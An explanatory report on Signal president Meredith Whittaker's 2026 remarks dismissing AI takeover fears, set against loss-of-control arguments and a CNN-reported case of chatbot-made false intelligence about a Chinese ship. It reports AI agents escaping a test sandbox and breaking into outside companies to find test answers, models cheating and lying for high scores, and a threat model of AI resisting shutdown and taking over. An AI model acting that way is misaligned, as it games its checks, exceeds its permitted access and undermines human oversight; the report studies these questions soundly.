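# Signal president Meredith Whittaker on AI apocalypse predictions and the careless use of AI

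## Who is Meredith Whittaker, and what did she say about AI in October 2026?

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the American non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a long-standing critic of how large technology companies build and sell artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2026 the BBC World Service published an interview with her by the journalist Megha Mohan, as part of its Global Women coverage. Much of the interview was about privacy, her years at Google and her advice to women who want to work in technology. In a short passage about AI, she dismissed warnings that it will turn on humanity as a fear with no scientific basis. She sees careless use of the technology as the more immediate danger.

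Some researchers and company heads fear a loss of control, meaning that AI systems would act against human intentions and people could no longer correct or stop them. Others think this fear draws attention away from things AI already does, such as extending surveillance or making work worse. Whittaker has held the second view for years. According to Tages-Anzeiger's *Signal-Chefin über künstliche Intelligenz*, she told a Berlin conference in 2023 that there was no sign of AI becoming a malicious superintelligence, a hostile AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

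### From Google to Signal

Whittaker studied literature and has no degree in computer science. She joined Google in 2006 as a temporary worker in an entry-level job, and told Tages-Anzeiger that she took it because she was broke. She learned the technical side from the people around her. She told the podcast host Guy Kawasaki, in *Meredith Whittaker*, that she shared an office with Brian Kernighan, co-author of the classic textbook on the programming language C, and asked him beginner's questions.

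She stayed at Google for more than a decade. *Meredith Whittaker*, a biography from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, credits her with leading product and engineering teams, founding Google's Open Research Group and co-founding M-Lab, a project that measures internet connection performance. M-Lab seems to have made her wary of data. She recalled in 2023 that even when measuring something as simple as connection speed, her team kept running into problems and was unsure whether its data were correct. She grew more uneasy when Google took up machine learning in earnest in the mid-2010s. She describes a similar worry in the BBC interview, where she remembers warning that Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to find drone targets with AI, would make bad intelligence and bad data look trustworthy.

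She learned of that contract from a colleague in late 2017 and opposed it along with thousands of other employees. The following year she helped organise a walkout by about 20,000 Google staff. Davies (2023), in *My concerns are more about people, institutions than the tech*, says the walkout was over the company's attitude to sexual harassment, and the organisers' five demands dealt with matters such as forced arbitration, unequal pay and the reporting of sexual misconduct. The BBC's account places the walkout between the Maven protest and Google's decision to give up the contract, so a reader could easily mistake it for a mainly anti-military protest.

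According to Davies, Google forced Whittaker out in 2019. She and the researcher Kate Crawford had already founded the AI Now Institute in New York in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI and the concentration of power in the technology industry. She became a research professor at New York University and advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. In September 2022, Signal announced that she would become its president, a newly created post.

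So she knows first-hand how a large company adopts AI and sells it to a government. That experience is relevant to a claim about careless use, but less so to a claim about what future systems could do, where her statement should be judged on the evidence like anyone else's.

### Signal and the dispute over encryption

Signal is a free app for text messages, voice calls and video calls. Estimates in the BBC interview put it at 40 to 70 million users, compared with roughly 3 billion for its main rival, WhatsApp, which also uses Signal's encryption. Signal's foundation relies largely on donations and does not sell advertising or user data. In 2024 it took in about $29 million and spent about $38 million.

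Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means that the sender's phone scrambles a message before sending it and only the recipient's phone holds the key to unscramble it. The server passes the message along but cannot read it. On a service without this encryption, the company that runs the servers can read messages, and so can an intruder who breaks in or a court that orders the company to hand them over. Signal also conceals much of the information around a message, such as a user's profile, contacts and groups. "If the government puts a gun to my head, they would have to shoot," Whittaker told Schweizer Monat, since Signal does not have the information to give. In 2016, for example, a US grand jury demanded records on two phone numbers, only one of which had a Signal account. The developers could supply only the times when the user had created the account and when it had last connected.

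Governments dislike this, and Mohan asked whether Signal would leave a country, including the United Kingdom, that forced it to weaken its encryption. Whittaker said it would, because some people rely on the app in matters of life and death. *Signal president says company will not comply* (Robison, 2023) reported that she had made the same promise about a British bill three years earlier. A week before the Brazilian version of the interview appeared, *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Signal was refusing to obey a Canadian bill that would widen police powers to monitor and collect personal data. The British government's case rests on protecting women and children. While he was still prime minister, Keir Starmer said that technology firms must detect and block nude images on children's devices or face legislation. Whittaker answered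 that children would get round any such measure and that it would bring an unprecedented degree of control over communication. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, told the BBC that the charity hears from children whom abusers have groomed, moved to end-to-end encrypted platforms and coerced into making sexual abuse material. In her view, companies are responsible for their design choices and cannot ignore the risks to children. Whittaker gave her own defence in response to a different case, in which Canadian police officers traded racist and misogynistic messages in a Signal group until one of them leaked the exchange. She replied that if they had talked in a kitchen, nobody would ask what to do about kitchens, and that a basic right has to hold for everyone, including unpleasant people. The comparison fits the police case better than it answers Govender, because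 her complaint is about strangers reaching children, and a kitchen does not give them a way to do that.

Encryption is also one reason the head of a messaging app talks about AI. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software on a user's behalf, so it needs access to that software. In June 2026, in The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*, Whittaker said one such assistant would need access to her credit card, browser, calendar and Signal messages. For Signal, she argued, this would amount to "a kind of a backdoor". The encryption would still protect a message on its way between two phones, but a program with permission to read messages on one of the phones could do so without breaking the encryption.

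### What she claimed about AI

Mohan's article first appeared in English, and the BBC's other language services translated it. The Brazilian version, dated 13 October 2026 and reprinted by Correio Braziliense, is the fullest of the translations discussed here. An AI translated the Turkish version, *Signal'ın direktörü Meredith Whittaker*, and a BBC journalist checked it. El Mostrador, a Chilean news site, ran a Spanish version, *Meredith Whittaker*, on 20 October. The translations agree on the substance but differ on a few points where a word or two changes the strength of a claim.

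In all three, Whittaker says that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no basis in science. Those last words are quoted from her, but the description of the fear is Mohan's. She names no forecast, paper or person, and the article doesn't include any argument she made for the claim. It is still a strong claim, because "no basis" means that there is no evidence for the danger, rather than that the evidence is weak or disputed.

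She went straight on to say that the risk is very real, but she denied that it resembles the stories in circulation and was rude about the people who tell them. In the Brazilian translation she calls them fanciful stories from alarmist boys, and in the other two she calls them ghost stories from overexcited young people. The Brazilian text also has the firmest denial, that the real risk has nothing to do with the stories, while in the Spanish text she says only that the stories are not what the risk is about. In all three, her tone conveys that she thinks the people who give these warnings are not serious.

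The sentence about careless use is the most relevant to policy, and in all three versions Mohan reports it as Whittaker's view without quoting her. The adjective varies too (irresponsible in Portuguese, careless in Turkish, negligent in Spanish), and nobody in the article defines it. A workable definition that fits her examples is relying on an AI system, or giving it access or authority, without checks that match the harm an error could do. On that definition, the same program can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. For example, a wrong date in a draft that an editor will read does little harm, while a wrong statement about a ship's cargo can do a great deal if officers act on it.

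Whittaker's main example was a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship with nuclear material on board, and that the United States had prepared a military response. Chatbots are programs that answer in ordinary written language. Current ones use a language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives. A likely continuation is often true, but when it isn't, the model can present a false statement as fact, which is usually called hallucination. There may be no warning sign, because the false sentence can be as fluent and specific as a correct one. Mohan's article treats the ship episode as an allegation, but Whittaker spoke of it as fact and said that the United States had almost gone to war with China. She also connected Project Maven to the American missile strike on a school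 in Minab, Iran, earlier in 2026. Palantir, the data-analysis company that took over the Maven contract from Google, told the BBC there was no evidence that its software was to blame.

Her last claim was that a system that supplies false intelligence and nearly starts a war cannot count as superintelligent by any standard. The Spanish version leaves this out. If the CNN report is right, her claim is hard to dispute as a judgement on the chatbot it describes. But it has no bearing on forecasts about later, more capable systems, so it does little to support her broader claim that the fear has no scientific basis.

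Whittaker's claim that the fear of losing control of AI has no scientific basis is independent of her claim about careless use, though she made them almost together. Someone can agree that careless use is the "more immediate" danger and still believe that loss of control is possible and would be worse. Whittaker thinks loss of control is a fantasy, but even a hundred well-documented cases like the ship would only support her claim that careless use is more immediate. To show that the fear has no scientific basis, she would have to examine the research people cite for it, which she did not do in this interview.

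### What the headlines made of it

The headlines were less accurate than the article. The Brazilian headline drops the comparison and presents careless use as the risk, almost implying that there is no other. The headline in El Mostrador introduces Whittaker as an influential voice who questions the risks to humanity, but in the text below it she calls the risk very real. The Turkish headline attributes to her a line about technology companies being responsible for their choices, which Govender said as a criticism of platforms like Whittaker's.

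Later retellings made her claim milder. In Kurir's *Šefica Signala odbija slabljenje enkripcije*, from Serbia, Whittaker says only that the scientific evidence for the warnings is not firm enough, which is easier to defend than her position in the BBC versions. According to Kurir, she also warns that people use systems whose limits they do not understand, accept the results as reliable and hand over more and more important tasks. This is a sensible explanation of careless use, but it appears in none of the three translations.

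ATV's *АИ умало изазвао рат између САД и Кине?* carries nearly the same text under a headline that translates as "Did AI almost cause a war between the United States and China?" The headline matches Whittaker's description of a system that nearly brought on a war, but it doesn't fit well with her main point, which concerns the people who use a chatbot's answer for military purposes without checking it.

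## Which predictions of catastrophe was she disputing?

Whittaker named nobody in the BBC interview, so any answer has to be inferred from the news at the time and her earlier remarks. In 2023 an interviewer asked her about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google and begun to warn about AI. In futurezone's *Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet* she answered that there was currently no evidence that AI could wipe out humanity and none at all that it could become conscious, and she called the warning implicit advertising for the companies that control AI. Her 2026 denial is so similar that she was probably thinking of the same kind of warning, though by then many more people were giving it, including some who ran AI companies.

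### What was in the news

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI said the models had targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, because they had concluded that it might hold solutions to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

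That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow this down if necessary. The letter does not predict that anyone will die. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi called this omission clever because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. The signatories did hold different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment about a "deadly race" in which survival depends on coordination. The Decoder noted that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because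 a plan is better than panic.

A blunter warning came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

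A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. He wanted companies to take longer over safety work, without halting development.

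According to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), Altman agreed within hours and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that the direction was correct but the details needed work. All three were endorsing a slower pace, which commits them to much less than endorsing a forecast that AI will kill people or rule over them.

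Of these, Coxon's post is the closest match for what Whittaker dismissed. He was talking about AI killing everyone, and the "overexcited young people" she mocks in El Mostrador sound more like Coxon, who is 27, than Hinton, who is in his late seventies. But a passing insult is weak evidence, and she may not have had a particular person in mind. The open letter is a poor match because it goes no further than people losing the ability to control AI.

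### The argument for loss of control

Most warnings that AI will turn on people rest on much the same argument. Paul Christiano gave one of its fullest recent versions in three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Whittaker cannot have been responding to them, because her interview took place about a month earlier, but the argument is much older. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI do what people intend, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

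The argument begins with how developers train AI. They set a modern system tasks, score the results and adjust it to make whatever led to a high score more likely, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The score is a stand-in for what people want, so a model can score well even when it hasn't done what they wanted. If a model passes a programming test by tampering with the test and the grader doesn't notice, training strengthens the tampering. Researchers use the word misalignment for a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Both claims describe observed behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example,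 were looking for test answers.

More capable AI systems also act more independently. One common measure is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need for them. Noahpinion, an economics blog, reports that this length doubles about every seven months. Christiano cited a test of jobs that take freelance workers about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems now did around 40% of these jobs acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. When a system works alone for longer, people have fewer chances to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

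The next step, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors, is partly observed and partly forecast. Anthropic's researchers have found that their models now clearly outperform people at one research task, speeding up the training of a model, when both have the same fixed amount of time. Nobody knows how long such gains can keep producing further gains. Christiano said in November that he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% recently, based on data in which he had little confidence. If it happens, people will have less time to find faults in one generation of AI before the next arrives, and they will understand less of what they are checking. In BetaKit's October article *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be so hard to follow that people would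 have to rely on AI to review other AI.

The argument then needs a misaligned system to resist correction, and this step is mainly an inference. A system will usually achieve less of its goal if its operators switch it off or retrain it to pursue something else, so it has a reason to stop them, or to hide what it is doing so that they never try. It needs neither hatred of people nor consciousness to do this, so Whittaker's 2023 view of machine consciousness could be entirely right without weakening the argument. Christiano thinks that the best-known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences he names are that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over, so on his reading the incident stopped just short of the step that is hardest to establish.

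The last step is purely a forecast that, at some level of capability, people could not stop such a system even if they all wanted to. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano says that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He expects they could use cyberattacks, manipulation and new kinds of weapons, and could commandeer robots. Switching them off would be dangerous as well as difficult, since a country or company that gave up its AI would be at the mercy of rivals that kept theirs. He described the harms from incidents so far as "very small-scale".

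Someone could accept the first half of this argument and reject the rest, for instance by doubting that cheating on tests would ever develop into resistance to being switched off. Whittaker says too little in the BBC interview to show which part she would dispute.

### Extinction, takeover and misuse

The phrase "AI apocalypse" covers at least three different claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another. Christiano's lectures are about takeover. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he would count it as the end of human self-determination even if everyone survived.

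Extinction is a narrower claim, since it means that nobody survives. It could follow from a takeover, but in principle somebody could also cause it by using an obedient AI system to design a sufficiently deadly disease. That would be misuse, which is the third claim. According to the news site Semafor, Amodei warned in a January 2026 essay that AI itself might seize power, that autocratic states might use it for repression, and that individuals might use it to create bioweapons. The last two are forms of misuse, since the AI does what its user asks.

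The precautions also differ. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written after Whittaker's interview, says that misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and tests. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside it, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong.

Whittaker spoke of AI turning on humanity, which describes a takeover, or an extinction that results from one, rather than a terrorist getting help from a chatbot. Nothing in the interview suggests that she thinks misuse is imaginary. Misuse is deliberate, unlike the careless use that worries her, in which someone trusts an answer without noticing that it is wrong. Amodei's fear about the internet is harder to classify because it involves a loss of control, but he measures the initial damage in dollars, and it could happen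 without AI ruling anyone.

### How likely, and how soon

People who warn of catastrophe disagree widely, partly because they are estimating different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, humans will go extinct. In December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at about 35 to 40%, according to the interview summary in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* (2026). People might survive a takeover, so Greenblatt's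 higher number does not necessarily mean that he considers extinction more likely than Hinton does.

In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgements. In his first lecture, on 9 November, he said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He also said the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real probability is much lower. He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This can be true even if their chance of dying in one is well below 50%, because an AI accident only has to be likelier than any other single cause.

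Two days later Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, but was now hearing from Christiano that it might happen in the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he said, in Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), which also reported that he was due to brief European Union leaders that Friday. Both men spoke after Whittaker's interview, so she could not have been answering these statements, but they show how the warnings developed.

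Amodei has been less consistent about numbers. He once gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but in his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what people do. He also seems to have some sympathy with Whittaker's impatience. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, and he calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

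Jensen Huang, who leads the chipmaker Nvidia, appealed to science that autumn before Whittaker did, saying in September that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science". Christiano more or less concedes the point about the figure. He says that there is no quantitative model behind any such number and no set of similar past events to compare with, so every estimate is subjective opinion. But a danger can be real even if nobody knows how to calculate its probability. Whittaker's claim, at least as the BBC reported it, was that the fear itself has no scientific basis, which goes much further than Huang's remark about a percentage.

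### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

Another candidate is a change in official vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, two weeks before the Brazilian version of the interview appeared, President Trump signed an executive order telling US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," Trump said that morning, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and a week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word made the technology sound fake.

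Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order's new term keeps the definition of AI in existing US law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition would include a program that recommends films, as well as the chatbot that, according to CNN, invented a report about a Chinese ship.

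This suggests another reading of Whittaker's remark, in *Signal'ın direktörü Meredith Whittaker*, that the system behind the ship report should not count as superintelligent. The remark doesn't answer Christiano and Amodei, who fear later systems, but it would be a very good joke and a fair criticism if aimed at a government that had just renamed its chatbots. But nothing in the interview shows that she had the order in mind, and she was already scoffing at talk of superintelligence in Berlin in 2023, three years before Trump adopted the word.

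## Did a chatbot nearly cause a US clash with China?

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East. This was Whittaker's main example of careless use. The article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), cites four unnamed people who knew about the episode and places it in the spring, during the American war with Iran. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept it when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

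Other outlets retold the story within days, but they repeated what CNN's sources had said and added no new witnesses. All the evidence therefore comes from four people, and outsiders can't tell how independent they are of each other. CNN's account is still detailed enough to show roughly where the mistake could have been caught.

### From the cargo list to the boarding party

The trouble began with the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, had produced intelligence about the manifest, and a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. Cargo can be hard to judge from a list, because the same pump or steel pipe may suit a factory or a weapons programme. The chatbot misjudged the cargo. A specialist in nuclear equipment might have spotted the error at once, but it seems that the analyst went ahead without consulting one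 or checking the answer against the manifest.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications). The Indian Express says instead that the analyst gave it the mixture. Analysts routinely combine such sources, but a careful one keeps track of which source supports which statement. When a chatbot combines them, its answer may mix an intercepted message, something from a public website and its own guess without distinguishing them. Somebody needed to trace the claim about nuclear components to specific evidence, but nobody seems to have done so at this stage.

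The analyst then used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This step may have done more than anything else to spread the mistake. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable, Ynetnews explains. That habit is reasonable as long as a trained person has to write the report, because setting out the evidence in the usual order gives the writer a chance to notice how thin it is. A chatbot can produce the same layout in seconds, whether the evidence is good or bad. Whittaker had much the same worry about Project Maven. Officials learned of AI's role in the ship report only when they examined it closely, so the report either had no label disclosing that role or had one that was easy to miss.

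The report went out across the military and immediately caused alarm. It is unclear whether a supervisor approved it first. Either a review missed the error, or a single analyst was able to send an unchecked claim about nuclear weapons to people who could act on it. Recipients began to plan an interception. At that point they needed confirmation from someone who had not seen the chatbot's answer, such as a second analyst working from the original intelligence, because having more people read the same report could not confirm the claim.

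Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces several paragraphs of CNN's text, which give the number of sources for each detail of the military's response. All four sources said the military had set plans in motion to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Some retellings attribute all of this to all four, which makes the most dramatic details sound better supported than they are.

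Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the report was wrong about the cargo. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an Argentine account, adds that they went back to the original data and found that it did not match the identification. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with the discovery. The analyst who wrote the report could have checked the claim against the data in the same way beforehand, when a mistake would have wasted only a little time.

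CNN's account, as others have relayed it, doesn't establish why the military looked at the intelligence again. It may always do so before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a planned safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late. But if the check happened only because someone had a doubt and acted on it, the next false report might get through.

People often propose to keep AI safe by having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what a system proposes before it takes effect. In the ship case, humans were involved at every step. An analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, officers trusted the report, and commanders started an operation that no AI system had ordered. A person adds little protection when they approve a claim without the time or means to test it. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how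 having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

### What nobody has established

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", which would rule out nuclear components but leaves open whether the cargo was harmless. The ship's name and the exact date are not public, so outsiders cannot check the story against shipping records.

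It is also unclear which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. The difference may be smaller than it seems, according to a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*: "The internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." The military had plenty of AI suppliers by then. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a reported deal in February for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, and partnerships with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, addressed to the defence secretary, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had agreed on 1 May to use technology from eight AI companies in classified systems. She complained that it had published almost nothing about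 the contracts.

If the chatbot could search secret databases itself, it was probably an approved system on a protected network, and the analyst may have been using it much as the Pentagon intended. In that case, better rules for checking output would help. If the analyst instead pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot, that would be a serious security breach regardless of the false answer, and the remedy would be to enforce rules that surely exist already.

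It is also unclear how close the boarding came to happening. "Preparing to board" could describe people in a helicopter above the deck or people collecting their equipment on a ship many miles away. As far as the retellings show, none of CNN's sources gave a distance or a time. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment, so there is no official account to compare with theirs.

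### How close to a war?

Whittaker said that the United States had almost gone to war with China. One of CNN's four sources similarly said that the false report "almost started a war", but that was a judgement about what might have followed, and the other three are not on record as sharing it. CNN itself was more cautious, saying that any operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict.

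The claim became more dramatic as others repeated it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) said only that the US had almost boarded the ship, as the sources described. Engadget wrote that the military had nearly attacked it. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* said the report had almost started World War III. Whittaker's version is milder than The New Republic's, but she too left out that the risk of war was one person's estimate.

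Two other US seizures, neither of which led to fighting with China, give some idea of what a boarding might have led to. In November 2025, American special operations forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and took goods on their way from China to Iran. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, report that the goods had uses in conventional weapons and that the Americans destroyed them. In April 2026, US forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman. President Trump said it held "a gift from China", and Beijing denied this at its regular press briefings, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026).

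A Chinese ship would have been more serious than an Iranian one because armed Americans would have been facing a Chinese crew over a false accusation, and someone might have been shot. Even so, the two governments would have had many chances to stop before a war, and they have handled such accusations without force. In the 1990s, American intelligence concluded that a Chinese ship, the Yin He, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Diplomats first asked the Foreign Ministry in Beijing whether selling the chemical abroad would be legal under Chinese law. *Spy vs Spy* (2018), ADST's collection of diplomats' recollections, describes how Washington then decided to send its ambassador, Stapleton Roy, to raise the shipment in person.

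There is fairly good evidence that a false AI-assisted report nearly led to an armed boarding, since four people described the preparations and nobody has publicly denied them. The claim that it nearly caused a war is speculative, but not foolish. Perfil similarly concludes that too little is public to say whether the operation would have caused a clash.

Whittaker's wording also differs from the sources in a smaller way. In the BBC's account of her example, a chatbot invented information about a ship carrying nuclear material. CNN's sources said that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they spoke of components for a weapons programme, which need not be radioactive. The chatbot could have made something up or drawn a bad conclusion from real data. Checking the evidence would catch either error, whereas a rule against invented facts would catch only the first.

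Whittaker was not the first to use the story against warnings about runaway AI. Ynetnews reports that CNN presented the episode as a more immediate danger than the loss of control that technology executives had been warning about that month. Her doubts about such warnings are older than the story, but CNN had already drawn the contrast she makes between the two dangers, so it is unsurprising that the example fits it well.

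### The Pentagon's push to use AI

The episode took place a few months after the Pentagon told its staff to use AI more. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", promising to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo announcing the strategy, quoted in Hindustan Times, called for putting leading American AI models "directly in the hands" of the department's three million civilian and military personnel, at every classification level.

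One way to reach them was GenAI.mil, a platform Hegseth launched around the end of 2025. He said it would let military members conduct deep research, format documents and analyse video or imagery "at unprecedented speed", according to The New Republic. The analyst used AI for two of these tasks, research and formatting, so the episode looks like an ordinary use of the kind of tool the Pentagon was promoting. But nobody has shown that the analyst used GenAI.mil, so the connection between the strategy and the false report is only circumstantial.

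Officials are in a hurry to use AI because they fear that the side with better AI would stay a step ahead in a war with China, and because they want to make battlefield decisions faster. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who had grown used to these tools might trust them too readily. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Another said that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If that is right, the false claim about the ship may be unusual mainly in how far it got.

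The Pentagon had no common rules for verifying what AI produced before anyone acted on it, officials told CNN, and different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies were using different tools under inconsistent instructions. An analyst could therefore follow every local rule and still send out an unchecked answer that an officer elsewhere assumed someone had verified.

A report of 14 October by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon was similarly lax in developing AI. In 2021 the department issued six principles for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and continued monitoring. The document is not binding, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, as saying "It's a memo, right, at the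 end of the day". The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach staff about the principles was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

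Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. They were also weapons and purpose-built tools, whereas the ship case began when an analyst typed a question into a chatbot. The GAO's findings therefore don't explain the false report, but they make it less likely that one careless analyst evaded a well-staffed system of checks.

### The senators' demand for an investigation

Within days of CNN's report, three Democratic senators asked for an official inquiry, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on 21 September. The three were Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, who holds the same position on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking for unrestricted access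 for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies.

The senators wanted the watchdogs to examine the ship case and the missile strike on the school in Minab, and to find out whether other serious failures of AI targeting had stayed secret. They also wanted the public to learn more about the results. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", above all when it might prompt an attack on a nuclear-armed adversary. No agency could guarantee that, just as none could promise that its human analysts would never be wrong. Their complaint that the Pentagon had put speed and experimentation ahead of effective governance is more practical, because a department can decide how much checking to require before it acts.

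The letter is worded more carefully in places than the news stories that prompted it. It calls the ship episode an operation driven by "potential AI-hallucination" and cites "a public report". Senators in these posts receive secret briefings, so they may have known more than they could write. But the text of the letter relies on CNN's story and does not independently confirm it.

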